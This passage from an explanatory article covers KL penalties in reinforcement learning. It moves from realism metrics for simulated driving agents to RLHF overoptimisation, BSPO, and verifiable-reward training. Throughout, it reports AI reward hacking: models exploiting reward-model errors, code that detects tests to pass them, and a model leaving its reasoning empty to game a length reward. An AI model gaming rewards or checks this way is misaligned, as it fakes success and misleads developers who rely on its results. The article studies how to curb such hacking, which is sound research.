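### Resembling people and avoiding collisions

These experiments often combine safety and resemblance to humans in one number. Huynh and Nguyen's failure count treats any departure of 4 metres from the human path as a failure, even if the agent has safely taken another road at a junction. Their agents had no information about where the human driver was going. SoftCTRL's lead over imitation grows if we count only collisions, but imitation is better if we count only departures from the path.

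The Waymo realism score has a related flaw. It uses 32 simulations of a scene to measure how probable the recorded speeds, distances and positions are. Chang and colleagues show a case where sensor noise made two recorded cars appear to collide, so simulated cars that avoided each other got a low score. In another case, the agent's map score fell because it continued safely along the road when the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

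A more realistic method can therefore be less safe. CAT-K is more realistic than SPACeR but has more collisions. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART scores 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for their own agents, but has more than twice as many at-fault collisions. A model that occasionally makes a small error and crashes can still reproduce typical speeds and distances very well, because crashes are too rare to affect an average much.

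The meaning of a collision rate also depends on who drives the other cars. In SPACeR's main test, the same policy drives every vehicle, so a low rate could come from conventions that only its copies share. Replayed human traffic is a better test of those conventions, but an agent can learn to fit the recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents directly against replayed traffic, at-fault collisions fell to 0.2–0.3% in that traffic but were 0.8–1.2% among copies of the same agent.

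Chang and colleagues tried to show that their SPACeR agents make better test traffic because they react. In one scene, a car under test changed lanes, and both the replayed traffic and CAT-K's vehicles drove into it, while SPACeR's slowed down. Across dozens of driving systems, safety scores measured in SPACeR's traffic also matched those from replayed traffic less closely than scores measured in CAT-K's traffic did. They take this as a sign of realism, but traffic that reacted wrongly would also lower the match. Checking for realism would require comparing the scores with how the same driving systems perform among real drivers.

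## How well do such penalties restrain language models?

Developers can apply a behaviour penalty to a language model with few changes. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The behaviour model, called the *reference model*, is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning.

The penalty is a standard part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, so training can exploit its errors. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples such as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. It reports that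 most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty to counter this problem as of 2026.

### A log ratio for every token

The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the penalty applies to every token:

reward for a token = score − λ × ln[π(token) / π_ref(token)]

π_ref is the reference model, and the score is zero until the last token. Suppose the reference model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The log ratios are 0.18, 0.92 and 1.39, which total about 2.5 nats. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by about 0.25.

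A single token can also receive a bonus. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the log ratio is −0.51, which raises the reward. The log ratio equals the KL divergence only when averaged over the trained model's own answers, and that average is never negative.

### Whose behaviour does the reference model describe?

The reference models of early RLHF were fairly directly linked to human conduct. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. Even these models had first been trained on all kinds of text, so they assigned high likelihood to answers that resembled the training data, whether or not anyone approved of those answers.

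Reference models are often less closely tied to human behaviour now. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reference model for one set of experiments. That model was trained to imitate answers written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A penalty for departing from such a reference model preserves behaviour copied from another AI model, including any reward hacks.

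The reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In that case, the reference changes with each round, as it did when engineers refitted the turbine's behaviour model. Suppose some feature of the answers follows a Gaussian, and each round shifts its mean by two standard deviations in the same direction. Each round diverges from the previous one by only 2 nats, but after five rounds the model diverges from the original by 50 nats.

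### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used the large one's scores as the true reward.

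The true reward rose at first and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point, even as the small reward model's scores kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was roughly

true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the curve looks like this.

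| KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 0 |

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked at a greater divergence and reached a higher value. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more, since its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

The finding about the KL penalty itself is less encouraging, because runs with and without it had about the same true reward at any given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty protects the model only by limiting how far it moves from its starting point, and developers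 still have to know the divergence at which true reward peaks.

The divergence at the peak also depends on the optimisation method. *Best-of-n sampling* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For 1,000 answers, that is at most 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for a similar improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method can be far too loose or too tight for the other.

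### How later work changed the picture

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm is less certain than the general shape.

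Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more preference data helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified problem in which the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

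gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The budget limits how strongly the policy can favour particular answers. The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. A budget much larger than log(pM) therefore adds no guaranteed benefit and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

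Suppose 1% of answers are relevant and there are 300,000 comparisons. The data then support a budget of about 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data would raise the budget to 11.0 nats but the maximum gain by only 12%, to 4.7 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, they optimised by best-of-n sampling and by directly reweighting answers, and reinforcement learning may use its budget less efficiently. The formula also describes a plateau, so developers can't use it to predict how bad the results become once they exceed the budget.

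### Penalising tokens the reward model hasn't seen

A KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, but the errors that training exploits are in the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore fit their behaviour model to the answers in the reward model's training data. They want to keep the language model's answers similar to those in that data, even if they are far from what the reference model would produce.

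Their method, BSPO, uses one network both to score answers and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token is *unsupported* if this network gives it a probability of 0.0001 or less. Whenever the language model produces such a token, BSPO replaces the estimated value of continuing from there with −15, which is lower than any real value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary estimates, so this is a threshold penalty on values.

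The idea depends on the reward model being less reliable for unsupported answers, and Dai and colleagues found that it was. In three training runs without BSPO, the reward model picked the better of two answers 72% to 76% of the time when the new answer contained only supported tokens, and 58% to 62% of the time when it contained any unsupported ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

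In simulations like those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, BSPO reached the highest true reward with all three sizes of reward model. Models trained with it kept improving at KL divergences where models trained with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to get worse. Dai and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with those of the initial model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers.

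| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test didn't include a tuned KL penalty for comparison, so the evidence that BSPO beats one comes only from simulated preferences. BSPO's published algorithm also keeps a KL term, so it adds to the usual penalty more than it replaces it.

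The threshold has to be roughly right. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. Long answers are more likely to include a token below the threshold. If such tokens make up 0.1% of the probability at each position, 39% of ordinary 500-token answers will contain at least one. A strange answer can also escape the penalty, as the six raises of the gain did, if each token is only moderately unusual.

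Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is well trained, and acknowledge that BSPO doesn't correct preferences the model learned wrongly. Even for supported answers, the reward model was wrong about a quarter of the time. They add that a prompt unlike those in the reward model's data may have no supported answer.

### Hacks that score as well as honest answers

Many developers now replace the reward model where possible with a program that checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The program can still accept wrong answers, and a KL penalty has a specific weakness when this happens.

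The exponential formula derived earlier implies that two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this known result to reward hacking. If a hack and an honest answer both pass the check, no KL weight can make the best policy favour the honest one more than the reference model did.

Suppose a reference model solves a coding problem honestly 6% of the time, writes code that only detects the tests 2% of the time, and fails the tests otherwise. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

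| Policy | Honest solution | Hack | Failure | Hacks among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6% | 2% | 92% | 25% |
| KL weight 1 | 14.3% | 4.8% | 80.9% | 25% |
| KL weight 0.2 | 69.6% | 23.2% | 7.2% | 25% |
| KL weight 0.05 | 75% | 25% | almost 0 | 25% |

A strong penalty reduces the number of hacks and honest solutions in the same proportion, so developers can change the ratio only by changing the check or the reference model. If a better check gave the hack 0.9 instead of 1, the hacks' share of passing answers would fall to 4.3% at a penalty weight of 0.05, but only to 23.2% at a weight of 1. The improvement is smaller at the higher weight because a strong KL penalty limits how far training can shift the model towards honest solutions, even when they score higher.

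Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. To measure the difference, Li and colleagues trained a tiny network, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and the wrong answer had on average 12.8% of the probability the network gave to the two accepted answers.

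Training without a KL penalty reduced this hack share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, although runs varied widely. This happened because training on a problem that rejects an answer makes the network less likely to give that answer on any problem, while training on one that accepts it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

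The size of the training steps also affected the results. When the steps were three times as large, the hack share for the shared wrong answer rose 60 percentage points from its starting level, while the separate wrong answers still became rarer.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 cancelled the improvement in the case with separate wrong answers. The hack share returned to the reference model's level, and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty. Hacks explain only part of that loss. A weight of 0.3 multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by 28, so if the reference model is right 1% of the time and never hacks, the best policy is right only 22% of the time.

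Fixing the check was more effective, provided the fix removed the right errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each stopped the check from accepting 64 wrong answers, one per problem. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the repair removed the wrong answer that all the problems shared, and 90.9% when it removed a different wrong answer for each problem. With the larger training steps, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38.

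The researchers deliberately taught the network its wrong answers before reinforcement learning, and each answer was only two digits long. Large language models may suppress or amplify their hacks in the same way, but this is still a hypothesis. The equal-reward result holds for networks of any size, but it describes the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

### Do developers keep the penalty when a program checks the answer?

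Many open projects drop the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm, GRPO, includes it, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes GRPO as the dominant method for verifiable rewards. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, Xiaomi's MiMo and Skywork-OR1 as projects that train without the penalty. Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it and also report substantial improvements. Li and colleagues describe the penalty as often small or absent in practice.

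The usual reason for dropping the penalty is that it holds back learning. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that the penalty limited how long answers grew. The Skywork team trained a model with a penalty weight of 0.001, then continued training with and without the penalty. With it, the model quickly moved back towards the reference model and its scores on a mathematics competition levelled off, so the team set the weight to zero for all the models it released.

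Such a small weight may have had so much effect because small divergences add up over long answers, as they do over long episodes. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token answer would receive a penalty of 0.1, which could outweigh a modest improvement in the chance of a correct answer.

*DAPO* also replaces the reward model with a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, because reward models are prone to hacking. This is a better safety argument than the claim that the model will move far from its starting point anyway, but it depends on how reliable the rule is. Li and colleagues cite cases in which test suites accepted programs that passed only the visible tests, and checks of the final answer rewarded invalid reasoning.

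Other experiments found little effect or the opposite one. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made relatively little difference to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on questions about space in visual scenes easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a weight of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model still found hacks despite the penalty. It left its reasoning section empty, and when the researchers rewarded length, it added more empty sections.

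The case for keeping the penalty is stronger when nothing outside the model checks the answers. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the reward is the model's own certainty, and moderate KL weights gave the best accuracy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) examined similar rewards for programming and found that a weight of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse of a small model.

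Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model even without an explicit penalty. Models that stayed closer also forgot less of what they could do before. But a model can keep its old skills and still learn to cheat on the new task.

These results come from open projects, most published in 2025, that used fairly small models. They don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use a KL term to train their current commercial models.
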